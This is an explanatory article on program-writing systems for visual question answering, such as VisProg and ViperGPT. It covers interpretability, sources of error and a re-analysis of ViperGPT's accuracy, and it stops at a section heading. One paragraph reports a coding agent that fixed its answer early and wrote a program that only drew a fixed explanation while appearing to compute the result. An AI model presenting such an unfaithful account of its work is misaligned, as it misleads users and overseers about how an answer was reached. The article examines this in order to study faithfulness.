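# Answering questions by writing and running a program: what the steps reveal and what they cost in accuracy

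## How a generated program answers a question

Visual question answering means answering a question in ordinary language about an image or a video, such as how many of the buses in a photograph are yellow. The dominant approach is the end-to-end model, a single neural network that takes the image or video and the question and returns an answer, with no intermediate steps that a person could read. Since about 2022, researchers have also built systems in which a language model writes a short program for each question. An interpreter runs the program, which calls other models as tools, such as an object detector, and computes the answer from their outputs. Similar systems use other tools to answer questions about charts and collections of documents. The people who build these systems usually call them interpretable because anyone can read the program and the values it produced. Being able to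 read the steps does not establish whether they are right, or whether they lead to better answers than asking a single network directly.

### A generator and an engine

The yellow buses come from Hu, Stretcu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Program Distillation*, where the reasoning has three steps: find all the buses, check whether each one is yellow, and count those that are. As a program it might look like this:

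```
buses  = find(image, "bus")
yellow = [b for b in buses if ask(b, "Is this bus yellow?") == "yes"]
answer = len(yellow)
```

The function `find` runs an object detector on the image and returns one cropped region per bus. The function `ask` sends one region and a question about it to a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Tools like these are the program's modules, and any of them can be wrong. `len` only counts the items in a list. The trace is a record of each line in a run and the value it returned. For a photograph with four buses, it would hold four regions, four yes-or-no answers, and a number.

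A program generator π turns a question q into a program, z = π(q). An execution engine φ then runs that program on an input x, which may be an image, a video or a set of documents, and returns the result, r = φ(x, z). The notation comes from *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017), which trained neural networks for both the generator and the engine. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) kept the symbols but used an existing language model to write Python, which the ordinary Python interpreter runs.

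The input x does not appear in π(q), because the generator receives only the question and a description of the tools. This description gives each function's name, inputs, outputs and purpose, usually with some worked examples. The generator does not receive the image, the video or the documents. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022), which introduced the system VisProg, states that the program is generated "without observing the image". Such a plan-then-execute program can still react to what it finds, because code has branches and loops. The generator might add a line for the case in which the detector finds no bus, but it has to anticipate that case. If the photograph shows a depot at night and the buses are visible only as rows of lit windows, the program still looks for buses by the method fixed beforehand.

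Neural module networks were the forerunner of this method. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) used a grammatical parse of each question to assemble a network from small trained modules, such as one that locates dogs and another that classifies colours. Johnson's group replaced the parser with a trained generator, which still needed some example programs to learn from. A language model that can already write code doesn't need that training.

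### What the program competes with

An end-to-end model computes a direct answer, r = f(x, q), from the input and the question together. Comparing it with a program is complicated because the program normally contains an end-to-end model as one of its modules. VisProg, for example, sends simple questions about parts of an image to a question-answering network that could also have taken the original question whole. The informative comparison is then between that network alone and the same network used within a program.

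For video, the simplest alternative is the captioning baseline, a fixed two-step method that captions every frame and then has a language model answer from the captions. Gupta and Kembhavi mention a similar method for still images, PICa, which turns a picture into captions, object names and attributes and gives that text to the language model GPT-3 along with the question. This method is partly open too, because a reader can inspect the captions, but the reader can't see how the language model gets from them to the answer. Since every frame gets a caption, nobody has to guess in advance which frames matter, though a caption may leave out the detail the question is about.

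A model can also reason in ordinary language, by breaking the question into smaller questions and answering them in turn. These steps resemble a program, but no interpreter forces the final answer to follow from the earlier ones. Researchers test whether the final answer depends on the written steps by planting mistakes in them and checking whether the answer changes, a method that *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) cites earlier work in which models frequently reached the same answer after the experimenters had cut short or corrupted their reasoning.

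The last alternative keeps the code but gives up the blind plan. An agent writes a piece of code, runs it, looks at the output and only then writes the next piece. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, express this as

C_t ~ P(· | S_t, I, Q)

where C_t is the code segment at step t, S_t the history of earlier code and outputs, I the image and Q the question. A plan-then-execute program is what remains of this formula when there is only one segment, the history is empty and the image is missing from the right-hand side. The agent can therefore change course after a bad result. The price is a more sprawling record, and agents that may write any code they like are harder to check than programs limited to a set list of tools. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation for visual tasks, makes this trade-off explicit: predefined tools leave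 bounded traces, while free-form code widens the range of visual operations and makes their relevance and faithfulness harder to verify.

### Five meanings of "interpretable"

People who call a program-writing system interpretable may mean any of five things:

- the plan is readable;
- the intermediate values are visible;
- the steps are correct;
- the steps are faithful, which is to say that they really produce the answer;
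- people do something better with the steps in front of them, such as predicting when the system will be wrong.

The program is itself a readable plan, at least for readers who know some Python. Making its values visible takes a little more work, because the engine has to log them. Hu and colleagues record every call to a vision module with its inputs and outputs, and VisProg shows each step as a small web page with the boxes and crops. A system with both a readable plan and visible values is inspectable. This is an advantage over a network that returns a single word, but a wrong program is as easy to read as a correct one.

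It is hard to check whether a generated program is correct. Surís and colleagues call it impractical to evaluate each module's intermediate output, because no one has labelled the correct outputs, and *Visual Program Distillation with Template-Based Augmentation* (2024) identifies the human effort of judging programs as an obstacle to doing it at scale. The usual shortcut is to check the final answer instead. Hu's group sampled five candidate programs per question, ran them all and, where labels existed, kept one whose answer matched the label. This filter removes many bad programs, but not those that reach the right answer by chance, which happens easily on yes-or-no questions.

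The strongest argument for programs seems to be their faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and they distinguish it from a plausible one, which people find convincing. Surís and colleagues say that their approach guarantees faithfulness "by construction", because the result comes directly out of the intermediate values. This is true in the yellow buses example, where changing one answer from yes to no lowers the count by one. The argument is weaker when the last line of a program passes everything it has gathered to a language model, which may answer from general knowledge without using that information. Each module is also an end-to-end network, and the program doesn't show what happens inside it. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating inherent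 interpretability as a claim until someone has verified it, which experimenters can do by disabling or altering a module and checking whether the answer changes.

A correct answer does not show whether the program computed it, as two programs in *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) illustrate. The task was to continue a row of three orange circles of growing size by choosing among four candidates. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, chose the same correct circle and got the same score. Claude Code's program measured the widths (21, 39 and 57 pixels), computed the constant difference of 18, predicted a width of 75 and tested the candidates against it. Codex had settled on the answer earlier in its session, and its program only drew the explanation at fixed coordinates. Given a different row of circles, Claude Code's program would compute a new answer, while Codex's would highlight the same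 position.

The steps can also be faithful when the answer is wrong. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a text version of the two-part scheme, in which a language model translates a logic problem into symbols and a deterministic solver solves it. It calls the reasoning faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", but that condition is unnecessary on the definition used here. If the translation is wrong, the solver still produces its answer by exactly the recorded steps, but the answer is to a different question.

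The most direct evidence in the early work that people can use a program's steps comes from Gupta and Kembhavi, who rewrote instructions after reading VisProg's steps. On a task of tagging people and objects by name, the score (F1, which combines precision and recall) rose from 63.7 to 75.7, and accuracy on image editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. They report no comparison with people who rewrote the instructions knowing only that the output was wrong, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. Better performance also would not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever it is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust it, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how it decides. They also rule out human ratings as a test of faithfulness, because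 people who rate how good an explanation looks are judging its plausibility.

### Where accuracy gets lost

Splitting a question into steps can make it easier to answer, but it also creates three sources of error that a direct answer does not have in the same form.

One source of error is a wrong plan. According to Hu and colleagues, generated programs omit necessary steps and include spurious ones. The older module networks had the same weakness. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, observes that the parse fixes the structure of the network and that the system cannot recover from parsing errors. It is less clear how often the plan is to blame. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 runs on GQA, a benchmark of compositional questions about images, and found that wrong programs were the leading cause of error, affecting 16% of the samples. *A Stepwise Distillation Learning Strategy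 for Non-differentiable Visual Programming Frameworks* (2023) also examined 100 GQA examples by hand for the same system, but found that faulty vision modules were the leading cause. Both samples are too small to establish which cause is more common.

Module errors are another opening, and they add up. Suppose that a program has N steps, that each fails with probability ε independently of the rest, and that the answer is right exactly when all N steps are. The chance of a right answer is then the product of N equal factors:

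P(right) = (1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN)

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a short proof that accuracy falls as steps are added. If each step is correct 90% of the time, five steps are all correct 0.9^5 ≈ 59% of the time, and ten steps about 35%. For all five to be correct 90% of the time, each step would need to be correct almost 98% of the time.

Both assumptions are questionable. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) calls the formula an intuition pump because language models' errors are correlated. With five steps at 90% each, the true figure can be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever fail on the same question, to 90%, if they always fail together. Photographs so blurred that every module fails on them move the figure towards 90%.

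An answer can be correct even when some steps are wrong. If the detector misses one yellow bus and the colour check lets an orange one through, the errors cancel and the count is correct. A later step may also repair an earlier one. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) planted numerical errors at the second, third and fourth steps of free-text mathematical reasoning. Accuracy fell by about 60% in each case, so a fair number of answers were still correct. A model reasoning in prose, or an agent reading its own output, may notice a mistake as it goes, whereas a running program has only the checks its generator wrote into it.

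The third loss occurs even when every step is correct, because a step passes on less information than it received. Andreas and colleagues encountered this in 2015. Their parser reduced both "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" to what(fly), although the right answers were "kite" and "kites", so they added a separate network that read the original question. In today's programs, information is lost in the values that modules return. A detector's crop removes the surroundings, a "yes" doesn't show how doubtful the case was, and a true caption such as "a man holding a cup" doesn't help answer a question about the man's expression. Su and colleagues see the same risk wherever a system has to translate spatial detail into a sequence that a language model can process.

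### Holistic questions

That third loss should matter most for holistic questions, whose answer depends on the input as a whole rather than on a few facts that can be looked up one at a time. Examples are whether a photograph looks posed, what the people in a video are trying to achieve over the course of the clip, whether the overall pattern in a chart is steady growth or growth with repeated setbacks, and how a narrator's attitude to her father changes across a novel. Counting the yellow buses in a photograph is not holistic, even though it requires searching the whole image, because it can be split into one small check per bus.

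Some questions, such as whether a picture looks posed, are hard to break down in advance into objects to detect or regions to crop. The generator can always write a single line that passes the entire image and question to a vision-language model, but this is equivalent to asking the model directly, and the trace doesn't show how it reached its answer. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence of the same limitation. It compared programs with ordinary language on Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that separates two sets of pictures. Language did better when the rule involved high-level concepts, and programs did better when it required exact calculation. This evidence is indirect, because a question can involve high-level concepts without depending on the image as a whole, and puzzles about abstract shapes are quite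 different from novels or films.

There seems to be no agreed test for whether a question is holistic. The benchmarks used for the early systems sort questions by other criteria. GQA sorts them by how their parts combine, OK-VQA by whether they need outside knowledge, and the video set NExT-QA by whether they concern time or cause. In NExT-QA, a question about why a child starts to cry would count as causal whether the answer is plain from a single second of the video or only from everything that came before.

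## VisProg and ViperGPT: programs that call vision models

VisProg and ViperGPT each connect a language model to a set of existing vision models, and neither team trained any of these models further. Each team had to decide how programs would be written and design a prompt that would get the language model to produce usable ones. Gupta and Kembhavi invented a small instruction format for VisProg and showed the language model examples of it. Surís and colleagues had their language model write ordinary Python and gave it the documentation for a library of vision functions. This difference affects how much of the work appears as separate steps in a trace.

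### VisProg: one module per line

VisProg's prompt contains an instruction to think step by step, example questions paired with programs written by a person, and finally the new question without a program. GPT-3 continues the pattern by writing the missing program. For GQA, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 questions and put up to 24 of them in a prompt. For image editing, they used only ten examples, with no accompanying images.

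Here is a program in VisProg's format, modelled on one of the published examples, for the question "What color is the lamp to the left of the sofa?":

```
BOX0    = Loc(image=IMAGE, object='sofa')
IMAGE0  = CropLeft(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)
ANSWER0 = Vqa(image=IMAGE0, question='What color is the lamp?')
RESULT  = ANSWER0
```

Each line calls one module and stores the output under a name that later lines can use. `Loc` is an object detector that accepts any object name, `CropLeft` crops the image to the part left of the sofa, and `Vqa` sends that part to ViLT, an end-to-end question-answering network. VisProg has 20 modules. Some run neural networks that detect faces, divide an image into regions or paint new content into it, and one gets facts from GPT-3, such as the names of the characters in a television series. The rest are plain routines for tasks such as cropping, counting and evaluating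 expressions.

VisProg's interpreter runs the program from top to bottom. For each line, it looks up the inputs in a table of names and values, runs the module and adds the result to the table. It also joins the small web pages for the steps into what Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale. In one example, the instruction is to replace the ground in a photograph with snow and the bear with a polar bear. The rationale shows the photograph divided into regions, the region selected as the ground, the repainted image, and then the same stages for the bear. If the result looked wrong, a user could tell whether VisProg had selected the wrong region or repainted the right one badly.

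The published VisProg programs contain no loops, and conditions appear only inside a module called `Eval`, which can, for example, return "yes" if a count is above zero. This keeps the programs short and easy to follow but makes it awkward to repeat a check for every object in a list.

### ViperGPT: Python and a documented class

ViperGPT's prompt looks like the reference manual for a Python library. It centers on a class called `ImagePatch`, which represents an image or a rectangular crop of one. The prompt documents each function of the class but leaves out the code that runs the vision models, which saves space and lets the team replace a model without changing the prompt. The prompt ends with the question, and Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing code, completes the text with a Python function that the standard interpreter can run.

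The main functions are listed below, with the model behind each one and what its output leaves out.

| Function | Model | Value in the trace | Missing from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find` | GLIP, an object detector | a list of crops | rejected candidates, and how confident the detector was |
| `verify_property` | X-VLM, which scores how well a text fits an image | True or False | the score, and how close it was to the cut-off |
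| `simple_query` | BLIP-2, a vision-language model | a short answer | the parts of the image that led to the answer |
| `compute_depth` | MiDaS, a depth estimator | the median depth of a crop | variation in depth within the crop |
| `llm_query` | GPT-3 | a text answer | where the fact came from |

A second class, `VideoSegment`, lets a program go through a video's frames one at a time. Its `select_answer` function gives GPT-3 the question, the possible answers and the information the program has collected, and GPT-3 chooses an answer.

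Because the programs are written in Python, they can have loops and branches, and the examples in the prompt use branches to handle failure. In the example for "Is there a backpack to the right of the man?", the program first looks for a man, and if it finds none, it passes the whole question to BLIP-2. The example for "What is in front of the horse?" passes the question straight to BLIP-2 through `simple_query`, following the advice in a comment about questions on such relations. The trace makes it obvious that this program is just one line of code around a direct answer from BLIP-2.

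Python also makes some assumptions easy to spot. Surís and colleagues asked for the car in the correct lane and added a comment saying where the picture was taken. The program searched for a car to the right of the image's centre when the comment named the United States, and to the left when it named the United Kingdom. A reader can tell from a single comparison sign how the language model interpreted "correct", and can object that the answer also depends on which way the camera was facing.

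### Counting black cats

Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, illustrate ViperGPT with the question "How many black cats are in the image?" With shorter variable names, their program is:

```
def execute_command(image):
    scene = ImagePatch(image)
    cats = scene.find('cat')
    black = [c for c in cats
             if c.verify_property('cat', 'black')]
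    return len(black)
```

The program has the same three steps as the one for yellow buses. GLIP finds the cats, and X-VLM checks each crop against the description "black". Only these two neural networks process the image. Python then filters and counts the results without error.

Suppose the photograph shows five cats: three black, one grey and one white. The trace below is an invented example.

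| Step | Value returned | What the photograph shows |
|---|---|---|
| `find('cat')` | 4 crops | 5 cats; a black one under a chair has no crop |
| `verify_property`, crop 1 | True | a black cat |
| `verify_property`, crop 2 | True | a black cat |
| `verify_property`, crop 3 | True | a grey cat |
| `verify_property`, crop 4 | False | a white cat |
| `len(black)` | 3 | 3 black cats |

The answer is right only because two errors cancel out, as could happen with the buses. A reader who looks at the crops can catch the colour check's error, because the trace shows a grey cat next to the value True. The missing cat is harder to notice because it has no crop or line in the trace, so the reader has to recount the cats in the photograph. This is a general weakness of such traces, because they record only what a module returned.

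Even after finding both errors, the reader can't tell why they happened. The detector may have missed the cat under the chair altogether, or detected it but discarded it because the confidence score was too low. The colour check may have mistaken a shadow for black fur, or the grey cat may have scored just above the cut-off. Someone trying to fix the system would have to run the modules separately to find out.

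In terms of the five meanings of "interpretable", this run has a readable plan, visible values and faithful steps, but two of the steps are wrong. Fixing only one of them would make the answer worse. If the detector found all five cats but the colour check stayed the same, the program would answer 4. This photograph is a counterexample to an advantage that Surís and colleagues claim for ViperGPT, that any improvement to a module directly improves the whole system. Their claim may well be true on average.

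VisProg would probably divide the same question differently. Its example programs pass whole phrases such as "dog laying down" to the detector, so a program in that style might be:

```
BOX0    = Loc(image=IMAGE, object='black cat')
ANSWER0 = Count(bbox=BOX0)
RESULT  = ANSWER0
```

This is easier to read than the Python version, but it reveals less. The detector now finds black cats in one step, and the trace contains a set of boxes and a number. If one of the boxes surrounded the grey cat, a reader would see the mistake but could not trace it to a separate colour check.

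### The original scores

The first results, from 2022 and 2023, suggested that programs might be more accurate as well as easier to inspect. Gupta and Kembhavi tested VisProg on four tasks. On GQA it scored 50.5%, compared with 47.8% for ViLT, VisProg's own question-answering module, when ViLT answered the original questions directly. VisProg's score came from running it five times per question, with a different sample of examples in the prompt each time, and taking the most common answer. A single run scored 48.2%, which is 0.4 points above ViLT. The test set had at most 20 questions for each of about 100 question types, so that lead amounts to roughly eight questions at most. Gupta and Kembhavi raised the single-run score to 50.0% with a hand-picked set of 20 examples, after adding four to cover failures they had seen on validation questions.

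The second task, NLVRv2, is to judge whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true. VisProg asks ViLT about each photograph separately and combines the answers with a logical expression. It scored 62.4%, again with voting, while a version of ViLT trained for the task scored 76.3%. In the other two tasks, VisProg tagged people and objects by name, with an F1 score of 63.7 on 100 instructions, and edited images, carrying out 59.8% of 107 instructions correctly. The authors judged the edits by eye and ignored visual flaws if an edit was right in substance. They report no rival system on either task, so these scores show that VisProg can do the tasks but not how it compares with other methods.

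Surís and colleagues reported the scores below for ViperGPT. "Zero-shot" means nobody trained the system on examples from the task. In RefCOCO and RefCOCO+, the system must find the part of an image that fits a description. RefCOCO+ leaves out descriptions that depend on location, such as "chair at the front".

| Benchmark | ViperGPT | Best other zero-shot score | Best score with training |
|---|---|---|---|
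| RefCOCO | 72.0 | 58.6 (ReCLIP) | 94.0 (OFA) |
| RefCOCO+ | 67.0 | 60.5 (ReCLIP) | 91.7 (OFA) |
| GQA | 48.1 | 44.7 (BLIP-2) | 72.1 (CRF) |
| OK-VQA | 51.9 | 50.6 (Flamingo) | 58.8 (PromptCap) |
| NExT-QA | 60.0 | none reported | 63.1 (HiTeA) |

The largest gains are on RefCOCO. When given the whole description at once, GLIP, the detector inside ViperGPT, scored only 55.0 on RefCOCO and 52.2 on RefCOCO+. Descriptions like "pizza front" suit a program because it can find every pizza, sort them by depth and return the nearest. The RefCOCO figures are somewhat ambiguous, because the paper calls them accuracy but labels the column IoU (intersection over union), which measures how much the predicted box overlaps the correct one.

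On GQA and OK-VQA, the natural comparison is with BLIP-2, which answers questions directly and is also one of ViperGPT's modules. BLIP-2 scored 44.7 and 45.9, and ViperGPT scored 3.4 and 6.0 points higher. One OK-VQA question illustrates how the program can help. When asked what the real live version of a toy does in the winter, BLIP-2 answered "ski". ViperGPT's program used BLIP-2 only to identify the toy, got "bear", and passed the rest of the question to GPT-3, which answered "hibernate". The program therefore had a second source of knowledge, GPT-3, that BLIP-2 alone did not have. Surís and colleagues also chose a different set of functions for each benchmark, and for OK-VQA they gave the generator only `simple_query` and `llm_query`. Khandelwal and colleagues later retested the system under more even conditions and attributed its gains over BLIP-2 to this selection of functions.

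The NExT-QA result was surprising at the time because ViperGPT had no video module and processed only single frames. On a subset of harder questions, it scored higher than the best trained system, with 56.4 against 47.8 on causal questions and 49.8 against 48.6 on questions about time, though it did not beat that system overall. The comparison doesn't include a captioning baseline or direct answers from ViperGPT's own modules, so it can't show whether the program was responsible for the higher scores.

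VisProg scored 50.5% on a sample of GQA that gives rare question types extra weight, while ViperGPT scored 48.1% on the standard test-dev set. The two systems also used different vision models, so these scores don't show that VisProg was better.

### What the authors claimed about interpretability

Gupta and Kembhavi call VisProg highly interpretable. They say that users can check a program's logic by reading it and find errors by inspecting the intermediate outputs. The visual rationale clearly shows both the program and these outputs, but the paper includes no experiment testing whether ordinary users can find errors this way. Gupta and Kembhavi looked for errors this way themselves in the analysis mentioned earlier, which covered all four tasks. For NLVRv2, they estimated that a better question-answering module could raise accuracy by up to 24%. This analysis is also their only evidence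 on whether the steps are correct, and it found many incorrect steps.

They also claim that the record helps people get better results. They tested this in the experiment described earlier, in which rewritten instructions raised the scores for tagging and editing. Users might have tried some of the changes anyway after seeing a wrong result, such as asking for the "most recent CEO of IBM" instead of the "CEO of IBM". Other changes seem to depend on the record. One new instruction contained the label "table-merged", the name of a category in the model that divides images into regions, which few users would guess without seeing the model's output. So the record probably did help, though we can't tell from the test by how much. The test also compared the old and new wording on the same images, so it measured whether users could repair known failures, not whether they learned to write better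 instructions for new images.

Surís and colleagues make similar claims about readable code and visible values, and support them with printed programs and traces. As evidence of faithfulness, they also report an experiment in which they replace a module's output with an uninformative default. For example, `find` returns the entire image instead of a crop. They then rerun the same programs and measure how far the score falls on the questions that use the module. On RefCOCO, they found that the vision functions and Python operations such as sorting, comparison and arithmetic mattered to a similar degree.

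The drop in score is evidence of faithfulness, because the score would not fall if the programs ignored what their modules returned. But it comes from the easiest case, RefCOCO, where the answer is a region of the image. If `find` returns the whole image, the program will usually return the whole image too, which is almost certain to be wrong. The functions offered for RefCOCO also did not include `llm_query` or `select_answer`, so the programs could not use a language model to turn the evidence into an answer.

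On NExT-QA, it can be unclear whether an answer came from the video. In one printed example, the question is what a boy did after dropping some sparkles on the floor. The program found the moment when he dropped them, moved on by one frame and got the caption "a child running with fire in his hands". GPT-3 then chose the answer "pick it up". That choice may have been based on the caption, since a boy holding fire could have picked the sparkles up again, or on what a child is most likely to do after dropping something. The trace would be the same either way. Replacing the caption with an uninformative one would help show which it was, but the paper reports no such test on NExT-QA.

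The intervention is less suited to finding which modules are responsible for errors, although Surís and colleagues also present it as a way to do that. The size of the drop measures how much the programs gain from a module as it stands. Disabling a module that never makes a mistake would therefore cause a large drop, while disabling one whose output is mostly noise might cause hardly any. Learning how often a module is wrong still requires checking its outputs.

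The ViperGPT paper claims that interpretability "aids performance rather than hindering it". Its evidence is a table of scores in which ViperGPT beats systems that are harder to inspect. But those systems also had access to different models and sources of knowledge, so the scores can't establish that ViperGPT did better because its program is readable.

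## Where ViperGPT's accuracy came from

ViperGPT's published scores can't show whether its programs answered questions better than BLIP-2, the vision-language model inside it, would have alone. To separate the programs' contribution from BLIP-2's, Khandelwal and colleagues ran BLIP-2 by itself, ran ViperGPT with several sets of modules, and built another system that splits questions up in ordinary language instead of code.

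### Three systems, five datasets

The team also ran BLIP-2 on its own, giving it the image and a prompt with the question and the words "Short answer:". They used the same network and settings as in ViperGPT.

For ViperGPT, they started from the public code and changed it back towards the published description, for example by restoring Codex as the program writer. They then gave Codex the documentation for all the image functions at once, whatever the dataset. For OK-VQA, Surís and colleagues had offered it only two functions, `simple_query` and `llm_query`. This choice settled part of the plan in advance, because a program limited to those functions can do little except query the image and then look up a fact.

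The system without code is called Successive Prompting. The language model InstructGPT asks one follow-up question at a time, BLIP-2 answers it from the image, and InstructGPT uses all the answers so far to ask another question or give a final answer. In one example, the original question is whether the food a woman is preparing has been fried. InstructGPT asks what is in the image, and BLIP-2 answers that a person is preparing a salad. InstructGPT then asks whether the lettuce has been fried, BLIP-2 answers "no", and InstructGPT gives that as the final answer.

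Besides GQA and OK-VQA, the team used three datasets. VQAv2 mostly tests basic vision, such as naming a colour or counting. A-OKVQA, a follow-up to OK-VQA, adds common sense and physical reasoning. ScienceQA, which *Learn to Explain* (2022) introduced, contains multiple-choice school science questions, and the team used only those with pictures. The team ran A-OKVQA both with and without answer choices, and VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA are open-ended.

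The datasets' own metrics score open-ended answers by comparing words, so "riding a horse" counts as wrong if the annotators wrote "horseback riding". The team also used InstructGPT to check whether each answer agreed with the annotators' answers. When they checked a sample by hand, InstructGPT's result was correct in 93% of the cases where it disagreed with the datasets' metrics. The table gives the InstructGPT-based scores for open-ended questions and plain accuracy for multiple choice (MC).

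| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA (MC) | ScienceQA (MC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 alone | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, all modules | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |
| Successive Prompting | 57.8 | 47.7 | 45.1 | 55.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 |

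### The gain over BLIP-2

With modules picked for each task, ViperGPT beat BLIP-2 by an average of 8.7 points on GQA and OK-VQA, scored by the datasets' own metrics. Without that selection, it trailed BLIP-2 by 0.8 points on average. Its gain on GQA shrank from 6.2 points to 2.1, and its gain of 11.1 points on OK-VQA became a loss of 3.6. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the original advantage came from the selection of modules.

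The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the two averages suggest. The average gain of 8.7 points comes from comparing ViperGPT's published scores with the team's own run of BLIP-2, which scored lower than BLIP-2's published results. Against those published results, the average gain was 4.7 points. The team also did not run ViperGPT with hand-picked modules in their own set-up, and they could not get the prompts that Surís's group had written for each task, so some of the fall may come from the missing prompts. It is safer to conclude that ViperGPT with a general set of tools was about as accurate as the BLIP-2 inside it.

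That conclusion holds under both scoring methods, although the leading system changes. Averaged over the four open-ended datasets, ViperGPT is 1.9 points ahead of BLIP-2 by word matching and 0.9 points behind by the judge's scores. On A-OKVQA, it is 7.7 points ahead by word matching and 1.8 points behind by the judge's scores. Because the difference depends so much on how answers are scored, it is weak evidence that either system is more accurate.

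ViperGPT's only large gain over BLIP-2 in the table is on multiple-choice A-OKVQA, where it scored 52.9 and BLIP-2 scored 26.2. BLIP-2's score is close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options, but it scored 63.5 on the same questions when it answered in its own words, so it was almost certainly using the images. The two systems chose their options differently. For BLIP-2, the team took the option that the network gave the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt. For ViperGPT, they listed the options in the prompt and had InstructGPT match the program's answer to the nearest one. Matching BLIP-2's free answers to the options in the same way would have been a fairer test, and I expect much of the gap would disappear.

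On ScienceQA, neither system did better than random guessing. BLIP-2 scored 37.0% and ViperGPT 36.0% on the validation set. *DDCoT* (2023) lists 40.1% for random guessing on the picture questions in the test set, which should be similar.

### Removing modules

The team then removed modules from ViperGPT. Without BLIP-2, it kept 84% of its open-ended score and 87% of its multiple-choice score. With BLIP-2 as its only module, it kept 95% of its open-ended score, and its multiple-choice score rose to 122% of the original.

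The two figures, 84% and 95%, add up to more than 100% because each is a separate system's score divided by the full system's score, and the modules overlap in what they can do. To find the colour of a bus, for example, a program can query BLIP-2. Without BLIP-2, Codex can write a program that finds the bus with the detector and uses X-VLM to choose the best match from a list of colours. Either method will usually work, so removing one lowers the score only slightly. Guessing also keeps every score well above zero, since many questions have only two plausible answers. On GQA the two reduced systems scored 46.9 and 47.8, and the full system scored about five points more than either.

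These results are compatible with the drop that Surís's group saw on RefCOCO when they disabled modules, because the two experiments differed. Surís's group reran the same programs, while Khandelwal's team removed the function from the documentation, so Codex wrote different programs. A small loss in the Khandelwal experiment means that other tools can replace the module, but it doesn't show whether the original program was faithful.

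The 84% figure for ViperGPT without BLIP-2 is less reliable than the 95% figure for ViperGPT with only BLIP-2. By word matching, ViperGPT without BLIP-2 kept only about 44% of its open-ended score, and its OK-VQA score fell from 37.2 to 7.7. The figure for ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 hardly changes, at 97%. Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT's answers may have been right but worded differently from the annotators' answers, or the judge may have been too lenient. The judge was the same version of InstructGPT that ViperGPT uses as its language module, and the team's check of the judge did not include the variant without BLIP-2.

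The 122% also needs some care because it averages 111% on A-OKVQA with about 133% on ScienceQA, where the full system scored below chance. This variant may also have crashed less often because it had fewer functions, though the paper gives no crash rates for it.

Comparing BLIP-2 alone with ViperGPT with BLIP-2 as its only module comes closest to isolating the program's effect. The program lowered the judge's scores on all four open-ended datasets, by between 0.4 and 5.7 points. With word matching, it raised two scores and lowered two. Writing code around BLIP-2 therefore brought no dependable gain. But Khandelwal and colleagues note that these programs often called BLIP-2 once and returned its answer, so the comparison can't show much about what longer programs could do.

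### Code or ordinary language

Successive Prompting also gets visual information only from BLIP-2, so the team compared it with the matching version of ViperGPT. On open-ended questions, Successive Prompting averaged 92% of ViperGPT's score. It beat ViperGPT on multiple choice, scoring 63.0 to 58.9 on A-OKVQA and 64.6 to 47.7 on ScienceQA. Splitting up a question can apparently help even without code.

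The systems differ in when they plan, as well as in whether they use Python or English. Unlike ViperGPT's generator, InstructGPT can choose each question based on the previous answers. One A-OKVQA question asks which position the red jacket will most likely finish in. Someone who sees the picture knows that it shows a ski race, and can look for the direction of travel and count the skiers ahead. The question doesn't mention skiing or a race, and Khandelwal's team call a program written from the question alone fragile. Successive Prompting's advantage on such questions may come from seeing intermediate answers, which an agent that writes code step by step would also see.

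Some of the ScienceQA score may have little to do with the pictures. InstructGPT chooses the final answer and may be using science it learned in training, but the paper doesn't test it without BLIP-2. A better end-to-end model could also do well without splitting the question into steps. *InstructBLIP* (2023), a successor to BLIP-2 further trained to follow instructions, reports 70.4% on ScienceQA's picture questions, though the two papers' test conditions may differ.

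ViperGPT also failed to answer some questions because its programs crashed. On VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA, 1 to 2% of programs stopped with an error while running. The rate was 3 to 4% on open-ended A-OKVQA, 12% on multiple-choice A-OKVQA and 18% on ScienceQA. Another 1% of the programs for multiple-choice A-OKVQA and 3% of those for ScienceQA were not valid Python. The A-OKVQA questions are the same in both formats, so adding a list of choices tripled the crash rate. On ScienceQA, most of the running errors came from programs that used an undefined name or a function that didn't exist. About a fifth came from reading a list item that didn't exist, which can happen when a program takes the first object found and the detector has found none. Crashes are easier to notice than errors like the missing black cat in the earlier example.

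Adding a few worked examples from a new task did not reliably improve accuracy on it. The team compared a prompt containing ViperGPT's general examples, rewritten to use only BLIP-2, with one containing three programs written for random questions from each dataset's training set. The tailored examples raised scores on VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA by an average of about 2 points. They lowered the score on open-ended A-OKVQA from 57.8 to 47.2, and lowered scores on the two multiple-choice tests by 1 to 2 points. Three examples are a small sample, and another three might have done less harm.

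### No clear pattern by question type

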